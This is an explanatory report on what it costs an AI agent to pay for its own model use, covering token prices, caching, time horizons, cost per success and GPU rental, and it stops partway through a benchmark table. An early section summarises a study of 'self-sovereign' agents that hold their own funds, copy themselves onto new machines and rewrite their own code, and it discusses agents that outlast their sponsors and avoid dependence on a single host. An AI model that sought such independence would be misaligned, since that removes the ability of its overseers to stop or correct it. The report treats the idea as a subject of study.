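# Large or small: which AI model could a self-supporting agent afford to run?

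## An AI agent that pays for its own computing

A self-supporting agent is an AI agent whose earnings cover everything it costs to run. One of those costs is the AI model at its centre. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available at a given date, usually succeeds more often than a small model but costs much more per attempt. The agent has to choose between them or use a mix, and the better choice depends on how much jobs pay, how often each model does them acceptably and how much a failed job costs.

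### What the agent buys

An AI agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that connects the model to tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment account. The program sends the model instructions and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model returns text specifying the next action. The program carries out that action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This loop continues until the job is finished or the money runs out.

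Every turn of the loop costs money. Companies charge for model use by the token, a unit of text roughly the length of a short word, and they count both the tokens that go into the model and those that come out. Because the program sends the growing record back at each step, a long job uses far more tokens than the finished work contains. The resulting bill is the inference cost, which covers running a trained model but not training it. Searches, databases and other outside services may add fees. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), a set of 304 test tasks in which actions have prices and the agent has a budget, presents a small version of the model-choice problem. An agent that always calls the most expensive tool wastes money, while one that always calls the cheapest gives wrong answers whenever cheap evidence is not enough.

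The agent can buy access to a model from the company that runs it and pay by the token, so it owes nothing while idle. Or it can rent hardware by the hour and run an open-weight model, which is one whose developer has published its parameters for others to use. The agent then pays rent even when it has no work. At a hypothetical rate of $2 an hour, a machine rented all day costs $48, which is $8 per busy hour if it works for six hours.

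As a compromise, an agent could pay a hosting company that runs open-weight models on its own hardware and charges by the token. Hosts vary in quality, though. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that testing an open model involves first finding a provider whose inference is stable and correct. An agent that depended on the model for income would have to do the same.

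### Why anyone asks whether agents could support themselves

Most agents today run on somebody's account and stop when that person stops paying. An agent that earns more than it spends doesn't need a sponsor. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) build their case on the idea that such an agent could keep buying computing after the person who launched it lost interest or disappeared.

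They describe four levels of independence. At the first, a human sponsor supplies the accounts and the computing. At the second, the agent holds and spends its own funds, and its expected revenue covers its operating costs. At the third, it can also copy itself onto new machines, and at the fourth, it can revise its own strategies and code. The question of which model an agent can afford arises at the second level, where the agent is still easy to stop because it depends on a particular host or account. Shutting that down disables the agent, however much money it has.

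Qu and colleagues accept that, in the near term, running costs may exceed anything an agent can earn, and they think this helps explain why no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. But they argue that an agent need only be profitable in some narrow kind of work, or only some of the time. Being profitable in narrow work does seem to be enough, since an agent that does one kind of job well doesn't need to be good at others. Whether being profitable some of the time is enough depends on how the agent gets its model. An agent that buys tokens can wait out a bad month for little more than the price of a small server, while one that rents powerful hardware needs savings to do the same.

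Few benchmarks record both revenue and operating cost, a gap Qu and colleagues also criticize, so it is hard to look up whether an agent earns more than it spends. Finding out requires combining success rates from one source with prices from another, and the two often come in different units.

### Two clocks

An agent-hour is one hour of clock time during which an agent is running. A human-equivalent hour is the amount of work that takes a skilled person one hour, however long the agent takes. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete successfully, so one agent-hour can cover several human-equivalent hours. METR attributes this speed largely to agents taking fewer actions, since they often write code in one go and have less to look up.

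Some published "hourly costs" count the hours a human would need for the task, while others count the hours the model runs. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord takes the cost of a task at the model's time horizon, a measure explained below, and divides it by the hours the task takes a human, so he divides the cost of a two-hour task by two. MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, reports that its M2.5 model costs about a dollar per hour of running. If that model worked four times as fast as a person, that would be about 25 cents per human-equivalent hour.

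Suppose a programming job pays $60 and takes a skilled person two hours. An agent does it in 30 minutes and uses $12 of tokens, and for the moment assume that the customer always accepts the result. (These figures are invented.)

| | Per human-equivalent hour | Per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $30 | $120 |
| Tokens | $6 | $24 |
| Left over | $24 | $96 |

Either column is correct, as long as earnings and costs both come from the same one. Someone who subtracts the $24 of tokens that the agent uses in an hour of running from the human rate of $30 an hour will conclude that it clears $6, a sixteenth of the true figure. The opposite mixture, $120 less $6, gives $114, which is too high. Server rent is charged by clock time, so agent-hours are the more convenient unit for earnings, and any cost per human-equivalent hour has to be converted to a cost per agent-hour first.

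For an agent that pays for its own computing, speed can matter as much as accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports latency simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Astra's success rate is seven points higher, but it completes about twice as many tasks per agent-hour, 1.09 against 0.53. An agent with a queue of paying customers would benefit from the doubled output, while one that spends most of the day waiting for work would gain little beyond the seven points.

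### The time horizon

Human-equivalent hours can also measure a model's ability. A model's time horizon, written T50, is the length of job, in human-equivalent hours, at which the model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of mostly software tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on each task six times, fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

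Horizons have grown quickly. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and its successor, Opus 4.6, at about twelve (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). METR's tasks had become too easy to separate the best models, and METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

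An agent's time horizon measures the length of the tasks it can complete, not how long it can keep running. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. So an agent that earns its money from one-hour jobs has to be good at jobs of that length, but it does not need a month-long horizon to stay in business for a month.

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success varies from job to job. GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it succeeded half the time, was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on around a third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that learned which jobs to turn down could do much better than 50%, while one that kept retrying a job it always failed would pay for tokens every time and earn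 nothing.

It is less clear how far time horizons carry over to paid work. METR's comparison suits a self-supporting agent in one respect, because the humans whose times it uses have little context for each task, like a freelancer on a first job for a new client. But the original tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check. METR (2026) noted in January that none of its tasks involved back-and-forth with a human, so the measure does not cover work where a client changes the specification halfway. Models also do worse where quality is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

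The gap may be large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on AI use inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Research inside an AI company is probably harder to hand over to an AI than a typical freelance job, so these ratios would be a poor way to adjust the horizons for freelancing. They are still a good reason not to take a success rate for paid work directly from the chart.

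The time-horizon scale is also imprecise and uneven. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human task times, as large as the ordinary variation between people, would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but barely change the doubling time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Horizons are useful for ranking models, but an agent's own record of accepted and rejected work would be better evidence of its success rate on a particular kind of job.

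### The accounts

Four quantities describe a single attempt at a job, meaning lawful work that a customer pays for:

- p, the success rate, is the probability that the attempt yields work the customer accepts.
- V, the job price, is what an accepted job pays.
- c, the attempt cost, is what one attempt costs to run, whether or not it succeeds.
- k, the failure cost, is what a failed delivery costs beyond that, for example in compensation or lost future business.

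With probability p the agent ends up with V − c. With probability 1 − p it gets no payment and loses c + k. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives

expected profit per attempt = pV − c − (1 − p)k

Setting this to zero and solving for p gives the break-even success rate. The formula treats V as fixed, so it doesn't account for how prices would fall if many agents bid for the same work.

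To get from one attempt to an hour, let h be the number of agent-hours an attempt takes, including time spent finding the job and waiting for the next one, and let F be the costs that accrue every hour regardless, such as server rent. Then

net earnings per agent-hour = [pV − c − (1 − p)k] / h − F

The agent's inference cost belongs in c if it buys tokens from a company, and in F if it rents hardware by the hour. An agent that runs an open-weight model on a rented machine therefore has a very low c and a high F, so its profit depends heavily on staying busy.

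Qu and colleagues' break-even condition requires expected revenue over a day or a week to at least cover inference, tools, cloud computing, transaction fees and the overhead of failures and retries. The formula here mostly agrees with theirs. It already includes the full cost c of each failed attempt, so a separate charge for wasted tokens would count them twice. It adds the failure cost k because their list covers the computing that a failure wastes but not compensation for the customer.

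### Three questions inside "the cheapest model"

People who ask for the cheapest model that could support itself may want the model that costs least per hour, the least capable model that breaks even, or the model that earns most per hour. Three invented models show how much these answers can differ. Each attempts the $60 job from before, an attempt takes half an hour, a failed delivery costs an extra $10, and fixed costs are 50 cents an hour.

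| Model | Success rate | Tokens per attempt | Tokens per agent-hour | Expected profit per attempt | Net earnings per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | $0.30 | $0.60 | −$3.30 | −$7.10 |
| B | 40% | $2 | $4 | $16 | $31.50 |
| C | 80% | $12 | $24 | $34 | $67.50 |

Model A costs the least to run but loses money every hour. It would lose money even if its tokens were free, because its failed deliveries cost more than its successful ones bring in. Of the three models, B is the least capable one that breaks even. Model C costs forty times as much per hour as A and earns the most.

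That last result depends on the prices chosen. If an attempt with C cost $35 instead of $12, C's profit would fall to $21.50 an hour, less than B's. C earns more than B only if an attempt with C costs less than $30.

The agent's savings also matter, because expected profit is an average over many jobs. Suppose an agent starts with $30. If it runs C at the original price and fails its first job, which happens one time in five, it has less than $8 left and cannot pay for a second attempt. With B, it could fail twice in a row and still afford a third attempt.

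## What an hour of work costs on a small and a large model

An hour of an agent's work costs the number of steps it takes multiplied by the cost of each step, where a step is one call to the model. *Agent Economics* (Stakenborg, 2026) estimates that a human-equivalent hour takes 50 to 120 steps, and uses 80 in its calculations. It puts the cost of a step at about $0.02 for a cheap model with little to read, up to $0.55 for a frontier model with a lot to read, and $0.22 in the base case. At 80 steps, an hour of work costs about $1.60 on the cheap model and $17.60 in the base case.

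Those are rough figures from February 2026. Recalculating them from token counts and later prices gives lower costs for both kinds of model, mainly because providers heavily discount text that a model has already processed.

### Counting the tokens

At each step, the model reads the record and writes an action. Providers bill the record as input tokens and the action as output tokens. Each output token costs several times as much as an input token. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for these "thinking tokens" at the output rate, even though they may see little of the text.

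Suppose the record starts with s tokens and grows by a tokens at each step. Over n steps the model reads

total input = ns + an(n − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so a job with twice as many steps costs more than twice as much. Suppose the instructions and tool descriptions take up 10,000 tokens (s) and each step adds 1,000 more (a), half written by the model and half returned by a tool. These values of s and a are invented. Over 80 steps, the model writes 40,000 tokens and reads 3.96 million. Only 89,000 of those it reads are new, and the other 3.87 million are re-read.

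Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they ran eight models on 500 real software issues, four times each, for *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical multi-turn chat about code, mostly because they kept re-reading the record. The paper describes the growth in input as exponential, but if each step adds roughly the same amount of text, the growth is quadratic, which is much slower over a long job.

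Providers discount the re-reading through caching, which means they store the results of processing the earlier part of the record and charge less when the same text is sent again. When Bai and colleagues ran their tests, OpenAI charged $1.25 per million new input tokens for GPT-5, $0.125 per million cached tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Even with the discount, cached tokens were the largest cost in every phase of the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model whose costs they broke down.

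Caches also expire. Anthropic charges for storing text according to how long the cache lasts, and Bai and colleagues assumed five minutes. An agent that waits longer than that for a test suite or a customer's reply may have to pay the full price to process its record again. For a 90,000-token record at $10 per million tokens, that costs 90 cents instead of 9.

### Prices in 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.8 at $5 and $25 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $2 and $12, as of 17 July. Google's smaller Gemini 3 Flash cost $0.50 and $3 in March. The table applies these prices to the invented 80-step hour and assumes that every provider charges a tenth of the input price for cached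 tokens.

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Hour without caching | Hour with caching | Per step with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | $41.60 | $6.76 | 8.5¢ |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5 / $25 | $20.80 | $3.38 | 4.2¢ |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2 / $12 | $8.40 | $1.43 | 1.8¢ |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 / $3 | $2.10 | $0.36 | 0.4¢ |

These are costs per human-equivalent hour. Without caching, Fable 5 comes close to the top of Stakenborg's range ($44 an hour). With caching, even Fable 5 costs well under half her base case. An hour on the large Fable 5 still costs about 19 times as much as an hour on the small Gemini 3 Flash.

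An open-weight model can be cheaper still. MiniMax M2.5's input and output prices added up to $1.50 in March, compared with $3.50 for Gemini 3 Flash, so the same hour of work might cost about half as much, or 18 cents. An agent working at four times a person's speed would then cost roughly 70 cents an hour to run, not far from the dollar MiniMax itself reports.

Measured runs suggest that the invented hour is about right. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) recorded the tokens that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used on programming tasks it solved at every reasoning setting. It averaged 14.7 calls and $0.27 a task with low effort, and 28.4 calls and $1.24 with much higher effort. At Sol's prices ($5 and $30), the invented job would cost $0.45 if cut to the first number of steps and $0.93 if cut to the second. The first estimate is too high and the second too low,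 but both are within a factor of two of the measured cost. Sol's measured cost was 1.8 to 4.4 cents per step, so 80 steps would cost about $1.50 to $3.50, or somewhat more once the record got long.

At the same pace, an eight-hour job takes 640 steps. If the agent kept the whole record, Fable 5 would read 211 million tokens and the job would cost about $233, more than four times as much as eight separate one-hour jobs. If a program replaced the old record with a short summary every 80 steps, the cost would fall to about $54 plus the cost of the summaries, but the agent might lose a detail it needs later. Stakenborg puts the cost at $17.60 for a one-hour task and $167.20 for an eight-hour one, which is only 19% more per hour. That increase seems reasonable if the agent summarises, but much too low if it keeps the whole record.

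Costs vary widely around any average. In the tests by Bai and colleagues, the most expensive of four runs on the same problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. The time a task would take a person was also a poor guide to its cost. Of the tasks that experts rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. The models' predictions of their own token use were consistently too low and correlated with actual use at 0.39 at best.

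An agent that agrees on a price before it starts should expect its own cost estimate to be too low, and it probably needs a spending limit at which it gives up. Such a limit may not prevent many successes, because accuracy peaked in runs of intermediate cost. In the most expensive runs, agents often reopened and re-edited the same files.

### When cheaper tokens cost more

The table above gives every model the same number of steps and tokens. PitchBook similarly assumes that every attempt uses 60,000 input and 12,000 output tokens, which costs $1.20 on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and $0.26 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In practice, models differ a lot in how many tokens they use, so a model with a lower price per token sometimes costs more in total.

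*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on nine sets of questions. In 55 of the 252 comparisons between two models on the same set (21.8%), the model with the lower listed price cost more to run. Gemini 3 Flash's listed price was 78% below GPT-5.2's, but it cost $643 to run on all nine sets, against $527 for GPT-5.2. A revised version of the paper, with 12 sets that included agent tasks, found reversals in 32% of comparisons.

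Most of the difference came from thinking tokens. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both solved one competition maths problem correctly, using much the same approach, but GPT-5.2 needed fewer than 600 thinking tokens and Gemini 3 Flash more than 11,000. Gemini 3 Flash therefore cost two and a half times as much, despite its lower price per token. When Chen and colleagues set the cost of thinking tokens to zero, 70% of the reversals disappeared.

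Small models can use far more tokens than large ones. *OckBench* (2025), a test of how many tokens models need to reason through problems, reports that of two open-weight Qwen3.5 models, the one with 9 billion parameters averaged 116,200 tokens and got 21.5% of the problems right, while the one with 397 billion averaged 26,200 and got 67.5% right. An attempt with the small model is cheaper only if its tokens cost less than 23% as much as the large model's, and a correct answer is cheaper only if they cost less than about 7% as much. An older comparison, Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, found that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones.

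Price lists also don't show some smaller differences. *Switchcraft* (2026), which describes a system for choosing among models, reports that the very cheap GPT-5-nano used thinking tokens on 86% of queries, compared with 12% for GPT-5.3-chat. Models also divide text into tokens differently. One model tested split the same input into about twice as many tokens, which doubles the effective price.

*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) puts thinking at a median of 94.7% of the cost of runs with reasoning switched on, whereas re-reading was the main cost in the bills above. The difference arises because the paper's figures come largely from single questions, where the model reads a short prompt, thinks and answers, while an agent reads a long record at every step. In the invented hour on Fable 5, all output, including thinking, accounts for only 30% of the cost. For agents, the number of steps affects the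 cost at least as much as how long the model thinks at each one.

Reducing a model's reasoning can therefore raise its cost. Sun and colleagues turned reasoning off on GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model in the same family as Sol. On the tasks Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls per task with reasoning off, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much. Too much reasoning was also wasteful. On a set of 89 computer-terminal tasks, raising Sol's effort from high to the next level led it to solve five tasks it had previously failed and fail eight it had previously solved. Each task had only one run per setting, so some of those changes were luck, but the extra spending brought no visible improvement.

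When two models' listed prices are far apart, the one with the lower price is usually cheaper to run. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had a listed price 20 times as high as MiniMax M2.5's, and it cost 33 times as much to run ($768 against $23). A twentyfold price gap is hard to reverse, and would outweigh even the fourfold difference in tokens between the two Qwen models. Listed prices are a poor guide, though, to choosing between two mid-priced models.

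### Measured cost per task

Measured costs are better where they exist. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, runs models on its Intelligence Index and divides the bill by the number of tasks. The index is a collection of tests that includes agent work, and since June the cost figures have taken cached tokens into account. Claude Fable 5 cost $3.25 per task and scored 60, while Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1.78 and scored 56. Fable 5's tokens cost twice as much as Opus 4.8's, but a task cost only 1.8 times as much.

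By August, three leading models, Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were within two points of one another on the index. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article on the newest of the three, notes that they differed more in cost than in capability. A newer model can also cost less than the one it replaces. In November, Artificial Analysis found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon cost about 17% less per task than Gemini 4 Carbon and scored slightly higher.

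The savings from moving below the frontier are much larger. In an August analysis of traffic on OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, the investor Tunguz found that the six most popular cheaper models delivered about 77% of frontier performance at 2.5% of Fable 5's cost. If the same cost ratio held per task, a task would cost about 8 cents instead of $3.25. The best open-weight models perform closer to the frontier than those six do on average. In September, the newsletter The Code reported index scores of 53 for the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and 44 for the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

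A model with 77% of the frontier's index score may succeed on far fewer than 77% as many paid jobs, because the score is not a success rate. The index also mixes short and long tasks, so there is no reliable way to convert its cost per task into a cost per human-equivalent hour.

Hourly cost also depends on how quickly a model works. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* lists GPT-6 Luna at 0.6 minutes per task at low effort. At that pace, a model could complete 100 tasks in an agent-hour, so even a model with a tiny cost per task can cost a noticeable amount per hour if there is enough work for it.

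SaaStr, a publication for software companies, reports that one hour of building software with a frontier model cost it $13.42. The calculated cost of Opus 4.8, $3.38 per human-equivalent hour, would come to $13.52 per agent-hour if the model worked four times as fast as a person. SaaStr's figure covers only one hour on one project, so the close match is probably luck, but it suggests the estimate is not wildly off. SaaStr also says that its routine tasks would cost 30 to 50 times as much if it used large models for them.

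### Buying tokens or renting a GPU

An agent that uses an open-weight model could rent a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models, instead of paying by the token. Whether renting is cheaper depends on how much work the agent can run on the GPU.

Let r be the rent per hour and t the token bill that a hosting company would charge per agent-hour for one job. If the agent runs m jobs at once while it is busy, and is busy for a fraction u of the time, renting is cheaper when

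u > r / (mt)

Suppose hosted tokens cost 70 cents per agent-hour, as estimated for MiniMax M2.5, and a machine able to run a similar model rents for a hypothetical $2 an hour. An agent doing one job at a time should never rent, because even if it were never idle, it would pay $2 for 70 cents' worth of tokens. To break even, it would have to be busy 71% of the time with four jobs at once, or 29% with ten. If the rent were $2.50, those figures would be 89% and 36%.

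Hosting companies can charge so little because a GPU can process many requests together in not much more time than it needs for one. A host with thousands of customers can keep its GPUs full, but a single agent mostly can't. Memory also limits how many jobs a GPU can run at once, because it has to either hold the cached record of every job in progress or process that record again.

Renting GPUs for a large open-weight model costs much more. Qwen3.8, which scored 40 on the same index in September, has 2.4 trillion parameters. It uses only 95 billion of them for any one token, but all of them have to be in memory. At half a byte per parameter, which is fairly aggressive compression, they take up 1,200 gigabytes. Seven GPUs with 192 gigabytes each would barely hold them, and an agent would more likely rent eight. Even at $2 an hour per GPU, that is $384 a day, or $16 an hour, more than the $13.52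 per agent-hour estimated for a busy Opus 4.8.

For a self-supporting agent with irregular work, buying tokens looks clearly better than renting. Renting starts to make sense for an agent with a small model and a long queue of jobs it can run in parallel. It might also suit an agent that worried about losing access to a provider and was willing to pay more to avoid that risk.

### Does greater capability raise the cost of an hour?

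So far the comparison has been between models available at about the same time. The trend in hourly cost is also disputed. If each new frontier model can do longer jobs only at a higher cost per hour of work, frontier models could become too expensive for an agent that pays its own way.

Ord argues that this may be happening. He starts from a chart, published with METR's evaluation of GPT-5, that plots each model's time horizon against the amount it may spend on a task. For a person, the line rises steadily, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. For a model, it rises at first and then flattens, because beyond some point extra tokens do not help.

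For each model, Ord finds the point on the curve where cost divided by time horizon is lowest, which he calls the "sweet spot". The cost at this point ranges from 40 cents per human-equivalent hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The human engineers on the chart cost $120 per hour. He also marks a "saturation point", where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. At both points, models with longer horizons tend to cost more per hour.

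Hourly costs rise steeply as a model approaches its limit. Grok 4 goes from 40 cents an hour at its sweet spot to $13 at the start of its plateau. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour at a horizon of 45 minutes and $120 at two hours, and o3 reaches $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He also warns that METR estimated the costs of the newer OpenAI models from those of o1, an older, expensive model, so the true costs could be several times lower. This seriously weakens the evidence, because o3 and GPT-5 account for much of the upward trend.

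A 2026 reanalysis of METR's run-by-run data reached the opposite conclusion. For each model, it used completed tasks that were about 0.8 to 1.3 times as long as the model's time horizon. It estimated the cost of each run from its tokens and divided that by the cost of hiring a person for the same task. For recent frontier models, the median was about 3%, with no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours. If a person costs $120 an hour, 3% is $3.60, close to the $3.38 calculated above for Opus 4.8.

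The two methods differ so much because Ord takes the budget per task that a model needs to reach a given horizon and divides it by the length of that horizon. METR, however, estimates the horizon from tasks of all lengths, including ones much longer than the horizon itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model with a two-hour horizon typically spends $2 on the two-hour tasks it completes, but also completes a few eight-hour tasks at $20 each. A limit of $2 per task would turn those long successes into failures and shorten the estimated horizon. Restoring the two-hour horizon would require a $20 limit, so Ord's method would give $10 an hour, although the two-hour tasks typically cost $1 an hour.

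GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but it needed a limit of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range. Across models, an approximate version of Ord's method gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times the median cost of successful runs near the horizon. The comparison defined the plateau slightly differently from Ord, so those multiples do not apply exactly to his published figures.

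Ord's number is roughly the spending limit needed to get everything a model can do, divided by the length of a middling job. This is useful for testing a model's abilities, but it is not what a typical hour of work costs. An agent can give up on a job that is getting too expensive, and it loses surprisingly little by doing so. When the reanalysis counted every run that cost more than 1/32 of the human price as a failure, the horizon still doubled about every three months, as it did without a limit, although some models dropped out under the tighter limits.

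The 3% figure is rough. METR's data give only the total number of tokens in a run, so the reanalysis assumed that half were input and half output, even though agents mostly re-read, which uses input tokens. Its cost estimates did match the exact costs on the few tasks where METR had recorded them. The lack of an upward trend is more trustworthy than the figure itself.

Counting only successes creates a selection effect. Of the tasks that take a person two hours, a model is more likely to complete the ones that are easy for it, and those also tend to be cheap. This probably explains why successful runs on long tasks cost a smaller share of the human price than successful runs on short ones. The smaller share doesn't mean that models become more efficient as jobs get longer.

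Adding the failed runs raised the median cost noticeably for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were expensive, but changed it little for most other models. There was still no upward trend. Costs also stayed well below human rates when the reanalysis used the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, where the selection effect is weaker.

But a self-supporting agent has to pay for its failed runs out of what it earns from successful ones, so its cost per completed job is higher than the median over all runs. On tasks at its time horizon, a model fails half the time. If failures cost the same as successes, 3% of the human price becomes 6% per completed job, and if they cost twice as much, 9%. Failures may well cost more. Bai and colleagues compared problems that all eight models solved with problems that none of them did. Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens on the unsolved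 problems, while GPT-5 used less than half a million more.

The reanalysis seems much closer to the costs that matter here. Ord's question is still a good one, because a new model can cost more than the last, as Fable 5 did. On METR's tasks, though, there is little sign that longer horizons have made an hour of work more expensive.

Customers may pay much less than $120 an hour, and the same token bill would then be a larger share of income. On a job that pays $30 per human-equivalent hour, a $3.60 token bill is 12% of the price before counting any failures. Even replacing Opus 4.8 with a free model that succeeded just as often would add only $3.38 an hour to the agent's earnings.

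## From success rate to profit per job

On a job that pays $100, raising the success rate by ten percentage points adds $10 to the average income per attempt. A human-equivalent hour on Fable 5, the most expensive model priced above, cost $6.76. A modest difference in success rate can therefore matter more than a large difference in token prices. The usual comparison, cost per success, can hide this.

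### Cost per success

Suppose an agent keeps attempting a job until it succeeds, and every attempt has the same chance of success, p, whatever happened before. Let N be the average number of attempts it needs. It always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p that attempt fails and leaves the agent where it started, so N = 1 + (1 − p)N. Solving this gives N = 1/p. Each attempt costs c, so

cost per success = c/p

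Write S for a small model and L for a large one. The small model is cheaper per success when c_S/p_S is less than c_L/p_L, or equivalently when

c_S/c_L < p_S/p_L

A small model that costs a tenth as much per attempt as a large one is cheaper per success if it succeeds more than a tenth as often. In the 80-step hour above, Gemini 3 Flash cost about a nineteenth as much as Fable 5. If Fable 5 succeeded on 80% of such jobs, Flash would be cheaper per success at any success rate above about 4.3%, although at a rate near that threshold it would fail nearly every customer.

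*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) gave the measure its name in the research literature and used it to compare ten models from 2024 and early 2025. The paper sorts them into three classes: lightweight models costing less than $1 per million tokens, large general-purpose models, and reasoning models. It assumes that for each problem the user would use the model or hire a human expert, whichever was cheaper, and averages the cost over each problem set. The table gives the best result in each class, in dollars per problem.

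| Problem set | Lightweight | Large | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 0.00005 | 0.0007 | 0.0011 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Questions testing for bias (BBQ) | 0.0074 | 0.0062 | 0.011 |
| Expert science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 18.58 | 10.43 | 8.07 |
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 1.31 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| Harder competition maths (AIME 2024) | 10.67 | 8.67 | 2.03 |

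Erol and colleagues conclude that lightweight models are the most cost-effective for basic arithmetic, large models for questions that need knowledge, and reasoning models for hard maths. Their results for single models fit this pattern less neatly. Reasoning models were cheapest on four of the six question sets, including school maths and the science questions, and lightweight models were cheapest only on two-digit addition, which every model could do.

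Lightweight models look better when the user can pick a different model for each problem. Removing them from the full collection would have roughly doubled the cost of school maths. On the hardest maths, removing them would have barely changed the cost, while removing the reasoning models would have raised it about fivefold.

These are old models, and costs were falling fast even then. On MATH-500, the lowest available cost halved about every 2.6 months. Much of the $10.67 for AIME is presumably the human expert's pay for problems that the lightweight model couldn't solve. A self-supporting agent that couldn't afford an expert would fail those jobs.

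### A $100 job

Cost per success and profit can rank models differently. Suppose, for example, that a job pays $100 and a failed attempt costs only its tokens.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20% | 70% |
| Attempt cost | $0.50 | $10 |
| Cost per success | $2.50 | $14.29 |
| Expected profit per attempt | $19.50 | $60 |
| Expected profit per dollar spent | $39 | $6 |

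A success costs less than a fifth as much with the small model as with the large one, but the average attempt earns three times as much with the large model. Which model is better depends on what the agent runs out of first.

If the agent runs out of customers, it should use the large model. With ten customers who each allow one attempt, it makes a profit of $195 with the small model and $600 with the large one. The small model saves $95 on tokens but completes five fewer jobs, which would have brought in $500 in total.

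An agent that is short of money but not customers should use the small model. With $10, it can make 20 attempts, complete about four jobs and come out about $390 ahead. The same $10 pays for one attempt with the large model, which makes $60 on average and leaves the agent with nothing 30% of the time. If the jobs are unrelated, all 20 attempts with the small model fail only about 1% of the time. The small model's advantage probably doesn't last, because four completed jobs bring in $400, enough for 40 attempts with the large model, and by then the agent is more likely to be short of customers than of money.

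If the agent runs out of time, the better choice depends on how fast each model works. The large model earns 60/19.50, or about 3.1, times as much per attempt, so the small model earns more per hour only if its attempts are more than 3.1 times as fast. Fixed hourly costs reduce both totals equally, so they don't affect the choice.

Cost per success does give the right ranking when money is scarce, because profit per dollar spent is V/(c/p) − 1. It also does when a customer lets the agent retry until it succeeds, provided the chance of success is the same on every attempt and the agent can tell when it has succeeded. The profit per job is then V − c/p, which is $97.50 with the small model and $85.71 with the large one.

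When each customer allows only one attempt, the large model is more profitable if

V > (c_L − c_S)/(p_L − p_S)

The right-hand side is the cost of each *extra* success from the large model, here $9.50/0.5, or $19. The large model earns more per attempt than the small one only on jobs that pay more than $19. If failed deliveries also cost money, this switching price would be lower, because the small model fails more often.

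### Cost and success in 2026

Several benchmarks now report both numbers for the same runs. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave models 21 small programming tasks in a real web application, such as bug reports and feature requests, and ran each model three times per task. They used hidden tests to judge whether each run succeeded. The costs per success below come from their August results and a September round.

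| Model | Runs solved (of 63) | Cost of all runs | Cost per success |
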